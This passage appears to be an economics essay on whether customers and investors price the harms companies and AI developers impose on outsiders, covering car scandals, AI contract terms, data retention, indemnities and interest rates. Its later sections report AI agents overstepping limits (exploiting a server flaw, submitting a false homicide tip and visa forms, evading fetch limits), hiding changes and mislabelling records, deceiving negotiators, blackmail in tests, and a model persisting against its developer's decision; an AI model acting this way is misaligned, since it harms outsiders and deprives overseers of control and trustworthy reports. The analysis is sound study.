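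The size of the reputational loss is less certain than the pattern. Armour and colleagues mention a study by Haslem, Hutton and Smith of a large sample of corporate lawsuits, which found smaller reputational losses than earlier work. They suggest the sample may have included less serious cases. The figures for accounting fraud therefore shouldn't be taken as typical of all misconduct that harms counterparties.

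### Volkswagen and General Motors

Two car industry scandals seem to contradict this pattern. In early 2014, General Motors began recalling cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position during driving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The fault was linked to 124 deaths, and many of the victims were in General Motors cars. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that made them run more cleanly during official tests than on the road. The extra pollution harmed anyone who breathed it, whether or not they had bought a Volkswagen.

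Volkswagen nonetheless lost much more of its value than General Motors. Its shares fell by 28.64% in about a week, according to Bruegel's *The impact of Volkswagen on the automobile stock market* (2015). Fortune's *Volkswagen emissions damages are still rolling in 5 years later* (2020) puts the loss over the first two months at 46%, or $42.5 billion. General Motors shares fell by just over 5% on 11 March 2014, after the company sent regulators a history of how it had handled the fault, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. The Truth About Cars (2014), a trade site, reported a loss of $3 billion over four weeks and attributed some of it to weak truck sales and trouble in Europe.

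Much of the difference comes from the penalties investors could expect. Under the Clean Air Act, the American government could seek up to $37,500 for each of some 480,000 Volkswagens, or about $18 billion. Bruegel cited that figure within days of the announcement. Going by Fortune's numbers, Volkswagen had been worth about $92 billion, so the maximum fine was about a fifth of the company's value and more than two-fifths of the value it lost in two months. Investors also had to allow for recalls, lawsuits and penalties in other countries.

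General Motors faced a much smaller bill than Volkswagen. In May 2014 it paid $35 million, the most the American road-safety regulator could fine a carmaker for failing to report a defect promptly. Its larger immediate cost was repairs. *GM ignition recall earnings hit* (Levin, 2014) reported that the company had raised its charge for recalls from $750 million to $1.3 billion. The new charge was between 2% and 3% of the company's market value and, like Volkswagen's possible fine, about two-fifths of the early loss.

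Investors also had reason to doubt that lawsuits would cost General Motors much, since its 2009 bankruptcy seemed likely to block many claims over older cars. Some claims survived, but car owners who had originally sought more than $77 billion for economic losses eventually settled for less than 1% of it, according to Cornerstone Research's *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation*. (General Motors' lawyers had hired the consultancy to work on the case.)

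Legal costs may account for even more of Volkswagen's loss than the possible American fine suggests. Damodaran (2015), a finance professor who specialises in valuation, put Volkswagen's loss of market value after the first month at more than €30 billion and thought investors had overreacted. By 2020, Volkswagen had counted €31.3 billion in fines and settlements. Investors in 2015 could not have known that total, so the close match may be partly luck. But if they expected legal costs close to that, lost reputation explains only a small part of the fall.

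Volkswagen's customers were victims too, because they had paid for cars that the company advertised as clean. The company's main American settlement was worth up to $14.7 billion. About $10 billion was for buying back cars and compensating drivers, and the other $4.7 billion was for reducing pollution and promoting cleaner vehicles. Much of the legal cost therefore came from harm to counterparties, so Volkswagen is a poor example of a company that lost value only because it hurt outsiders.

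The scandal also did some reputational damage. Bachmann, in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimates that it cut the annual American sales of other German carmakers by 34.6%, which Volkswagen's fines cannot explain. Buyers may have suspected that other German companies were deceiving them as well, in which case they were protecting themselves. But some seem to have cared about the pollution. Valletta, Parrotta and colleagues (2026), in *When guilt fades*, compared new car registrations in 19 countries and found that sales of the affected Volkswagen models fell by 50 to 60 percentage points more where environmental concern was higher. Sales largely recovered within a year, and many buyers who avoided those models chose another car from the same group, such as a Škoda.

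How the news came out probably mattered too. Carberry, Engelen and Van Essen (2018), in *Which Firms Get Punished for Unethical Behavior?*, studied 345 cases of misconduct in five European countries. Share prices fell further when the first press reports gave clear and credible evidence that the company was responsible and that the misconduct came from deeper problems within it. Volkswagen quickly admitted its deception, and its chief executive resigned. According to The Truth About Cars, most General Motors shareholders were pleased with how their chief executive was handling the recall. So investors can react strongly to one case and mildly to another for reasons that have little to do with who the victims were.

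### When the fine is the main deterrent

If companies lose little except legal penalties for harming outsiders, the returned share depends mostly on how large the penalties are and how often the authorities impose them. Suppose a factory's pollution does $100 million of damage. The owner would pay $60 million if caught, but the authorities catch only half of such offenders. The expected payment is $30 million, so the returned share is 30%. If the factory had cheated its customers instead, lost sales might have made up the other $70 million, but a polluter can usually expect to keep those sales.

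A regulator that sets fines only by the seriousness of the offence will therefore deter harm to outsiders less than equally serious harm to customers. In VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, Armour and colleagues argue that penalties should be much greater when the victims are outsiders. The average British fine in their sample was only slightly higher in such cases, at 0.19% of market value compared with 0.13%. They note that banks later paid far larger fines for misconduct in currency markets and over Libor, a benchmark interest rate. Average penalties for American polluters have also risen since the 1980s and 1990s, but have fallen relative to the companies' market values.

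## Which AI risks do customers and investors already price?

A business that uses an AI model can lose money if the model gives wrong answers, if the developer leaks or keeps its confidential files, or if somebody sues over what the model produced. The business has a contract with the developer, and it can ask for better terms or buy from someone else. Developers' contracts show which of these losses the developers have agreed to cover and which they leave to the customer.

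### Wrong answers and interrupted service

When a model is unreliable, whoever relies on it usually bears the loss. A law firm that files a brief citing nonexistent cases, for example, has to answer to the judge. The firm can see much of this risk in advance, because common errors turn up quickly in a trial run. It can also leave its AI provider. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard contract for businesses that use its Claude models, for example, lets a customer end the agreement at any time without giving a reason.

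Developers have reason to take that threat seriously. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calling the risk that businesses would switch to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in number of business customers only that April. The complaints were about cost, not safety, but customers could also switch if a model gave them bad answers.

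Unreliable models cost developers money almost entirely through lost sales, because developers promise customers little compensation. Anthropic supplies its models' outputs "as is", gives no warranty that they are accurate, and leaves the customer to decide when a person should check them. The customer must also warn its own users that factual statements in the outputs may be false. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) similarly make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, including any purchases.

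Many cloud-computing contracts include an uptime credit, a partial refund when the service is unavailable for longer than the provider promised. Anthropic's standard terms offer the service only "as available" and include no such credit, though a large customer could try to negotiate one. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement requires the company to email business customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do. This notice doesn't compensate customers, but it helps them decide whether to stay.

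There are good reasons to leave much of this risk with the customer. A wrong date may be harmless in a birthday message but ruinous in a court filing, and only the customer knows which it is writing. If developers had to pay for every mistake, they would have to raise prices for all customers, so people writing birthday messages would help pay for errors in court filings. Competition can still push developers to make their models more accurate, at least where customers can tell which models make fewer mistakes.

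### Confidential files

Banks, hospitals and law firms owe their own clients confidentiality, so they could lose clients and face lawsuits if their data leaked from an AI developer. They cannot easily judge how well a developer guards its servers, but they can check how long it promises to keep their data. A limit on data retention gives them some protection, because thieves cannot steal data from a developer that has already deleted it.

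Some organisations had zero-data-retention agreements with Anthropic, under which the company did not keep their prompts or the model's outputs. In June 2026 Anthropic overrode those agreements for its most capable models. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, it would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days to look for dangerous uses.

The rule made the models hard to use for companies that could not let a supplier hold sensitive records. By late August, Reuters reported, Anthropic was planning to let business customers keep the data in their own cloud storage. Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026) described the plan as a concession. Anthropic confirmed it on 1 September, 12 weeks after the rule took effect. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that more than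 100 customers helped develop the new system. Until it was ready, eligible customers would again have zero retention on two of the models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The dispute may also have cost Anthropic revenue. The company discussed Fable's data-retention issues in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October for its first public sale of shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists those issues among the reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion. He also blames unpopular models and a strong rival from OpenAI, and mentions claims that demand dips at that time of year, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown came from data retention. But if customers bought less because Anthropic kept their files, they were already pricing the risk of a leak.

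*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the new system, which entered public testing in November. Customers store their conversations in their own cloud accounts, encrypt them with their own keys and pay for the storage. Software searches the conversations for suspicious patterns, but no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read them. If the software finds something, it alerts the customer's security team with a report that contains no prompts or answers.

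Customers wanted privacy, but Anthropic had been keeping the data partly to protect other people. An attacker can split a job into several requests that each look harmless, so software that screens them one at a time may miss the attack. Pogorelec notes that the older safeguards for zero-retention customers screened requests this way. By restoring zero retention in September, before their replacement was ready, Anthropic may have made some attacks on outsiders harder to detect. Monitoring also helps customers, since it can reveal that a thief is using a customer's stolen login. But the companies with contracts could negotiate the balance between privacy and monitoring, while the people an attacker might target could not.

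### Lawsuits over what a model produces

A company that publishes AI-generated text or pictures knows it may face a claim from somebody whose work the model copied. It can seldom tell which works went into the model or how closely an output resembles one of them, so inspecting the product does little to reduce the risk. Instead, it asks the developer for an indemnity, a promise to cover the company's losses from certain claims.

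Anthropic announced an indemnity for its business customers in December 2023 (Proskauer, *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*). Under the current terms, Anthropic defends paying customers against claims that the service, its training data or its outputs infringe intellectual property. It also pays any damages a court awards and any settlement it approves. The contract's general limit on liability does not apply to this promise. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers 2026) reports that the prospectus also informs investors of uncapped indemnities.

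OpenAI gives a similar indemnity to its enterprise customers and to those who build its models into their own products. Both companies exclude customers who knew, or should have known, that they were infringing. Anthropic also excludes claims arising from material the customer supplied or changes the customer made to the output. OpenAI does not pay if the customer switched off or ignored its filters, citations or safety features, and it gives no indemnity for test versions of its products.

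These exclusions give both sides a reason to be careful. A customer with unconditional cover could paste in a rival's brochure, ask for a close imitation and leave the developer to pay for any resulting claim. With the exclusions, the customer bears the risks it creates, and the developer bears those that come from its choice of training data and from how readily the model repeats it. The developer can save money on claims by licensing more of its data or by blocking outputs that copy too closely.

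Competition for customers seems to have driven these promises. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites unlimited indemnities as an example of what AI providers have had to offer to keep up their sales. But the promises cover only intellectual property, so if job applicants sue a recruitment agency whose AI system discriminated against them, neither company's output indemnity applies.

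### Why authors could collect $1.5 billion

Most of the writers whose books Anthropic used to train its models were third parties, yet in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle their lawsuit. A federal judge had ruled that training a model on books could be lawful, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirated copies. The settlement covered about 500,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each.

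The authors had several advantages over most victims of an externality. They held a legal right that Anthropic had infringed, and they could show whose books it had downloaded. American copyright law also lets owners claim damages without proving what they lost, generally from $750 per work up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 500,000 books, that comes to between $375 million and $75 billion. And because they sued as a class, no author had to pay for a whole case to recover $3,000. In Coase's terms, the court gave thousands of scattered people a cheap way to deal with one company.

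Anthropic's insurance did not pay the whole bill, according to Sellers, so at least part of the cost came back to the company. The returned share may even have been above 1 for some books, since $3,000 is much more than the price of a copy. (What an author lost is debatable, because it depends on what a developer would have paid for a licence.)

The settlement concerned how Anthropic obtained the books, not what its customers did with the outputs, and Anthropic had offered its indemnity almost two years earlier. But both arose from copyright owners' right to sue. Copyright owners may be able to sue a company that uses a model as well as the one that built it, so customers feared lawsuits and wanted protection. The owners' legal rights therefore affected the contract between Anthropic and its customers, even though the owners were not party to it.

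Customers would have had no reason to ask for that protection if the outsiders had no claim against them. For example, copyright does not protect an illustrator's general style. If a model learns to imitate it and her commissions stop, she may lose more than an author whose book Anthropic pirated. But the companies that use the model's pictures face little legal risk from her, so they are unlikely to ask the developer to cover her losses.

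### What investors charged companies that use AI

Shareholders bear losses too, and share prices may reflect their concerns before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked for this effect in American share prices after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They reasoned that the release made investors more aware of AI's usefulness and its dangers, such as data breaches and biased decisions. If so, companies that managed these risks badly should have lost value compared with those that managed them well.

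Ceccarelli and Wang measured the quality of risk management with ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. They used scores that the ratings firm MSCI had issued by the end of October 2022, before anyone could have adjusted them in response to ChatGPT. They excluded technology companies to study businesses that use AI rather than develop it. They sorted the companies into five groups by score and added up each one's abnormal returns from the day before ChatGPT's release to ten days after it.

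Shares in the lowest-rated group returned 2.9 percentage points less than expected, while those in the highest-rated group returned 1 point more. For a company worth $10 billion, the gap of about 4 points equals $400 million. The gap came mostly from the lowest-rated companies, since differences among the other four groups were small and statistically insignificant. The ratings mattered mainly at companies with greater exposure to AI, which Ceccarelli and Wang measured partly by how many of their staff had AI skills and how many of their tasks AI could do. Among these companies, the effect came mainly from the social part of the score, and ratings for privacy and data security had the strongest link with returns.

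Ceccarelli and Wang fit these results into a model in which a company's chance of a serious incident is

p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

Here p₀ is the chance without AI, z is how heavily the company uses AI, s is the quality of its risk management, and η sets how much the two matter together. Both z and s run from 0 to 1. At a company that uses AI as heavily as possible (z = 1), raising s from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the last term from 0.64η to 0.36η, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the term only from 0.16η to 0.04η. The worst-managed companies therefore have the most to gain from improving. Ceccarelli and Wang built this assumption into the model by choosing a squared term, so the model does not prove it, but the share prices are consistent with it.

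Investors seem to have demanded a higher return for bearing the risk. Analysts did not cut their profit forecasts for low-rated companies relative to high-rated ones, but options that pay out if a share price collapses became relatively more expensive for low-rated companies' shares. Better data protection could therefore make it cheaper for a company to raise money.

Some of the share-price gap may have had other causes. On the day ChatGPT was released, the chair of the Federal Reserve signalled smaller interest-rate rises, and American shares rose about 3%. That news would not obviously hurt companies with poor privacy ratings and heavy exposure to AI more than others, but ESG scores may reflect other differences between companies. Ceccarelli and Wang found a similar pattern in November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. That supports their explanation,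 though investors could have worried about losing a supplier as well as about safety.

Returns over the next two years are harder to interpret. A portfolio that bought the lowest-rated shares among companies with high exposure to AI and bet against the highest-rated ones gained about 55% between January 2023 and December 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang see the gain as investors' reward for bearing the risk of a disaster. It might also mean that investors had marked the lowest-rated shares down too far.

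The study excludes technology companies, so it cannot show whether investors charge AI developers for risk. Its model also measures an incident only by the cash the company loses. If a retailer leaks its customers' addresses, shareholders bear the fines and lost sales, but they don't lose money from any further harm to the customers.

### The case for governing AI through markets

Tomei and colleagues think that markets could do much more. They propose to use insurance, audits, buyers' procurement standards and investors' checks to reward safer AI, alongside regulation. Many large companies hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot measure its risks, so a developer that could demonstrate its system's safety would have more to sell. They express a project's value to a company as

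risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

where E(X) is the expected financial return, σ(X) measures how widely the return might vary, and λ is how much the company dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a project has an expected return of $10 million with σ = $4 million, and the company's λ is 0.5. The project is worth $8 million to it. If an independent audit justified cutting σ to $2 million, the value would rise to $9 million. The buyer would pay up to $1 million for that assurance, so the developer would have a reason to make the system more predictable and to let auditors in.

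Tomei and colleagues add that customers can enforce safety without an inspector by refusing to buy unsafe products. They cite commercial property owners, who fitted new roofs after insurers raised premiums in disaster-prone areas. They also want developers to disclose risks in a standard form so that buyers can compare them. Anthropic's retreat on data retention supports part of their case, since customers won a substantial change within three months, faster than most legislatures could have acted.

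X, however, is the return to the company that buys the AI system. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that X leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately includes it, and that companies too enthusiastic about AI may underestimate even their own risks. They do not claim that markets alone can protect society. Their proposals could still help outsiders indirectly. For example, an auditor who checks that a developer can protect its customers' files may also make it harder for criminals to steal the model.

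### How well are customers protected?

Even customers have trouble pricing rare failures. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in every 10,000 requests. A company that tries it on 1,000 documents has about a 90% chance of seeing no errors. If it then sends the model a million requests a year, it should expect about 100 errors a year. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble its real work.

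Developers' published safety tests only partly fill this gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a safety test or whether the developer withheld bad results. Developers can also influence when outside assessors examine confidential information, what they examine and what they publish. The paper proposes independent audits at four levels of assurance. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

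If a rare failure does occur, the contract may leave most of the loss with the customer. Anthropic's standard terms exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and limit the remaining damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The indemnities are the only exception to these limits. A customer that pays $200,000 a year could therefore recover at most $200,000 of a $3 million loss, unless an indemnity applied.

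| Cause of the $3 million loss | Most the customer could recover |
|---|---|
| A court awards damages to a copyright owner over the model's output | $3 million, unless an exclusion applies |
| Anthropic leaks the customer's files, and the customer pays for the clean-up | $200,000 |
| A court awards damages to a patient whom the model's advice harmed | $200,000 |
| The customer loses sales after relying on a wrong answer | Nothing |

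The customer might get less than the table shows, because it would first have to prove that Anthropic broke the contract or acted negligently. Some countries' laws may also override parts of the contract, and the two sides can agree to different terms in writing. But under the standard contract, a copyright owner's claim against the customer could cost Anthropic 15 times as much as a leak of the customer's own files.

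Consumers have less bargaining power than companies. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic's limit on an individual user's damages can be as low as $100. A subscriber who pays a $5,000 penalty after following bad tax advice might recover only a small fraction of it. She can cancel, but losing one subscription would barely affect Anthropic, and she cannot renegotiate the terms. Consumers also had no zero-retention agreements to defend in June 2026. Anthropic told them that the new rule did not affect them, because it was already keeping their conversations for safety purposes.

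## Why do misuse and loss of control stay unpriced?

A business that buys an AI model can bargain over leaks and lawsuits, but most people whom misuse or loss of control would hurt have no such leverage. Markets fail to price these two dangers for different reasons. The person who misuses a model is a customer who gains from the harm. Loss of control may hurt customers along with everyone else, but no single customer can reduce the danger much by buying a different model.

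### When the dangerous user is a customer

A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write convincing emails to pensioners gets what he paid for. He will not pay extra for safeguards, and he may leave if the developer adds them.

Filters meant to stop attackers also block honest customers, because a filter can't determine a user's intent. Security staff who want to repair a program ask about its weaknesses in much the same words as thieves do. Because attackers are rare, even an accurate filter mostly stops honest people. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 90 dangerous ones and almost 10,000 harmless ones, or about 111 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

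Some of those honest users will move to a developer with a looser filter. If the developer has a million customers who each pay $240 a year, and the filter drives away 1% of them, it loses $2.4 million a year. Even if the filter prevents $90 million of fraud against outsiders, it pays for itself only if the returned share, r, is at least 2.7%. Even that small a share may not return to a developer whose customers neither suffer from the fraud nor hear about it.

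Developers know that refusals annoy people. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with new safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it assured users that the model should refuse only on "a very narrow set of topics" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You*). This commercial pressure can improve a filter, because a more precise one bothers fewer honest customers, but it also discourages a broader filter that would catch more attacks and make more mistakes. Similarly, in the dispute over data retention, customers objected to monitoring that partly protected third parties.

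Some customers want safeguards on their own users, but they have little reason to pay for safeguards on anyone else's. A school may pay for a model that will not explain bomb-making to its pupils, and a company may want to know if a thief has taken over an employee's account. Even a bank targeted by criminals who use AI gains almost no protection by choosing a developer with strict safeguards, because the criminals can use another developer's model.

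Most buyers would not notice weak safeguards. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to harmful misuse in some tests where they operated a computer. In a few instances they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. A company that uses the same models to fill in spreadsheets would get equally good spreadsheets with or without this weakness.

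### When one buyer's choice barely matters

Almost all customers would choose the model with the lower risk of loss of control if two models had the same price and quality, but they have very little reason to pay more or accept lower quality to reduce that risk.

Suppose a company is choosing between two models. The better one would save it an extra $100,000 a year, but comes from a developer that takes more risks with losing control of its AI. Buying it raises the chance of a worldwide catastrophe by one in ten billion. If the company's owners would count the catastrophe as a $1 billion loss to themselves, the added risk costs them 10 cents. If eight billion people each put their own loss at $1 million, the same added risk costs the world $800,000. The company buys the better model. Other buyers face the same choice, so their purchases can add up to a serious danger that they all fear. Pinter's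 investors are in the same position as these buyers.

The invented probability also makes the company's problem look easier than it is, because a real buyer would not know whether the added risk was one in ten billion, a thousand times that, or zero.

Loss of control may be easier to fix than misuse. Buyers who fear loss of control might welcome a rule that bound all of them, because each would give up a slightly better model in return for everyone else's restraint. A rule against misuse, by contrast, takes something away from the customers who cause the harm, and they will look for ways around it.

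### Rivals, and harm that nobody can trace

Competition raises the cost of caution, as Askell and colleagues argued, and it can also make caution less effective. Suppose five developers each run a filter that stops 90% of attackers, and that the filters fail independently. An attacker who tries all five has a 41% chance of getting past at least one. If one developer switches its filter off, every such attacker gets through, and the other four developers' spending on filters no longer stops any of them. In the inequality C < r × (p₀ − p₁) × H, a permissive rival shrinks p₀ − p₁, the amount by which a developer's spending can reduce risk.

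Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make this worse because users may be able to remove their safeguards. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) notes that open models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones. A leading developer's filter can therefore still stop attacks that only the best models make possible, at least until other models catch up.

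Rivalry also weakens the case for caution about loss of control. If a careful developer delays a model and its customers move to a careless competitor, the danger comes from the competitor instead. A developer can conclude that racing ahead makes the world safer, because a less careful developer would otherwise lead. Several rivals can believe this about each other, though they cannot all be right.

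A developer also loses business or pays damages only if somebody knows that its model was involved. A fraudulent email doesn't show which model wrote it. An attacker may use one model to find a target and another to write the program, then edit the result by hand. If investigators can trace only one attack in 20, a developer that pays in full for every traced attack still covers just 5% of the harm.

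### The false tip in Philadelphia

A small case shows how an AI system can affect outsiders without any customer noticing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes things its Claude models did on real websites during tests and in-house work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it should have left alone, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

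On 18 July, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields blank.

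Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that tests produced 20 visa applications on a US State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The government had not processed any of them when the problem came to light.

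Anthropic judged that the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact. They also weren't full loss of control, since the company could stop and correct its models. But the Philadelphia police had no contract to cancel, and no customer received bad work, because the model was taking part in a test. The tip was anonymous, so detectives had no way to trace it to Anthropic, and only the company had the records connecting the two.

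Anthropic nevertheless notified the agencies, briefed the White House, restricted some of its models' internet access during testing and began changing their training. This was more than buyers had asked for, though a company that cared only about profit might do the same if it expected the incidents to become public or feared new rules. According to Prokerala, the incidents led the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems, so at least some of the pressure came from a government.

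An earlier case affected outsiders more directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

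### Would developers endanger themselves?

Aircraft makers care about safety even without a tax on crashes, because people will not board planes that crash often. Some sceptics apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that an unsafe technology can do great damage only if most of the danger falls on people who do not use it, and that the more dangerous it is, the fewer people will want to build or buy it, since an AI system that killed everyone would also kill its makers.

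This is a weak defence against misuse, since a developer's owners are no more exposed than other people to a fraud against pensioners. It is stronger against loss of control, but how much stronger depends on the size of the owners' stake. Suppose a thousand people own a developer whose shares are worth $1 trillion, and each values the lives of their own family at $100 million. A catastrophe would then cost them $1.1 trillion in total. They can earn $50 billion by releasing a model a year early, which would also bring customers $500 billion in benefits. As before, the assumed cost of the catastrophe is $1 million for each of eight billion people.

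| | Gain from early release | Loss in a catastrophe | Highest added risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's owners | $50 billion | $1.1 trillion | 4.5% |
| The whole world | $550 billion | $8,000 trillion | 0.007% |

Self-interest would stop the owners from adding 10 percentage points to the risk, but not from adding 1 point, at an expected cost to the world of $80 trillion. Even if they valued their families' lives ten times as much, their limit would fall only to 2.5%, so they would still accept the 1 point. If anyone survived to sue, the damages would far exceed the firm's assets, so no court could make the firm cover the loss.

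People who share a danger may also accept it to gain an advantage over a rival. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. One crashed in Greenland in 1968 and scattered radioactive material, though there was no nuclear explosion. American planners had accepted the chance of such accidents because they feared the Soviet Union more. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had little power to make the bombers safer. The episode also partly supports the sceptics, because the United States ended the flights and relied on missiles and submarines instead.

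AI developers can reason like those planners. If the owners in the table believe that a competitor would create nine-tenths of the added risk anyway, they can count an early release as adding only 0.1 point of risk instead of 1. Their own expected loss then falls from $11 billion to $1.1 billion, against a gain of $50 billion.

Another reply to the externality argument is that the main danger comes from ignorance. Developers would suffer in a catastrophe too, so they do not want one, but they cannot easily predict what widespread use of AI will do over several decades. Research might solve that problem, but a tax would not. The distinction is useful, but each problem makes the other worse. Finding out whether a model is dangerous costs money, and a developer that would bear only a small part of the harm has proportionally less reason to find out. And when several developers judge the same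 risk, the one that underestimates it most is likely to act first.

### Do customers already pay for alignment?

Another objection is that markets directly reward alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developer and users intend. An agent that ignores instructions or fakes its work is useless, so a developer that fixes these faults will sell more.

For faults that customers can see, this is largely right. If a coding agent deletes a database, or reports passing results for tests it never ran, the user can discover it and buy from someone else. The methods that fix these faults may also make loss of control less likely, in which case outsiders benefit from work that customers paid for. Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing the misaligned behaviour seen in its early blackmail tests, where models in invented scenarios threatened people to get their way.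 It's hard to know how much of that progress is due to customers.

The incentive weakens when the agent's behaviour is hidden. Later case studies by Anthropic include agents altering records, hiding a change to a program's code and mislabelling a transcript. A customer cannot pay less for an agent because of behaviour she never discovers. If she checks 5% of her agent's work and it cheats on ten jobs in a year, she has a 60% chance of catching none of them. Developers therefore compete to sell agents that seem honest to customers who check only a little of their work. A system that could tell when people were checking might pass every test a customer could afford and still be dangerous.

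Customers may also be happy with an agent that harms somebody else on their behalf. Axios reported that in some tests, Claude Opus 4.6 manipulated or deceived other participants more readily than earlier models did when prompted to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective". A company that uses an agent to negotiate with suppliers might welcome that behavior.

Anthropic described most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Customers want some persistence, because an agent that gives up at the first error message is tiresome to use. In September, Anthropic called its models' actions in incidents during cybersecurity exercises misaligned, but noted that the models were always trying to solve the exercises it gave them. It also thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody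 tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

Making AI systems more willing to disobey is not a safe answer either. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which Claude reported that a new Anthropic model seemed to have failed a safety test. A fictional version of the company's chief executive looked at the evidence and rejected the concern, but Claude kept raising it and coached an employee on whistleblowing. Anthropic called this "clear misaligned behaviour". If the danger had been real, the public might have welcomed Claude's persistence. But people who worry about loss of control also fear an AI system that overrules its developer whenever it thinks it knows better. Customers are likely to pay for systems that obey them, but that doesn't settle how those systems should treat everyone else.

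### Should fear of extinction raise interest rates?

Investors might still reveal how much danger they see, even if they do not charge developers for it. In 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. They argued that investors who expected advanced AI soon would push these rates up whether they thought it would make them rich or kill them.

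People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow against their future income. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money. A simplified textbook formula puts the two effects together:

i = ρ + γ × g + δ

Here i is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If γ is 2 and expected growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, the interest rate rises by 16 percentage points. If δ rises from zero to 3%, the rate rises by 3 points. The formula leaves out uncertainty about future income, which can lower rates by making people save as a precaution.

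Fear of extinction would lower bond prices and raise interest rates. At an interest rate of 3%, a promise of $100 in ten years is worth about $74 today. If investors come to believe there is a 20% chance that nobody will be alive to collect, they will pay only about $60, which raises the promised yearly return to 5.3%.

Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong. In an interview recorded in March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not appeared in interest rates.

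Low interest rates are some evidence that investors do not expect a major change soon. High rates would be harder to interpret, since investors might expect a boom, fear extinction or think both possible.

### Why no asset pays out after extinction

Someone who expects a flood can insure her house or bet against companies that own property near the river, because she expects to be around to collect. After extinction, nobody could collect on any bond, share or insurance policy.

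*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) shows how the risk of extinction affects asset prices. An asset's price today depends on what it will pay in each possible future and how much investors would value the money there. If everyone is dead, no payment has any value, so a 20% chance of extinction before a certain date takes 20% off the price of everything that pays out on that date. Two bonds otherwise worth $80 and $40 would fall to $64 and $32, and the first would still cost twice as much as the second.

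The same would be true of bonds from a reckless AI developer and a careful one. Creditors charge a risky bank more than a safe bank because they would lose more by lending to it. But if the reckless developer destroyed the world, its creditors and the careful developer's creditors would lose equally. A lender could not protect itself by moving its money from one to the other, so it has no reason to charge them different rates for this danger. (It might still charge the reckless firm more for smaller accidents that leave courts and bondholders in place.)

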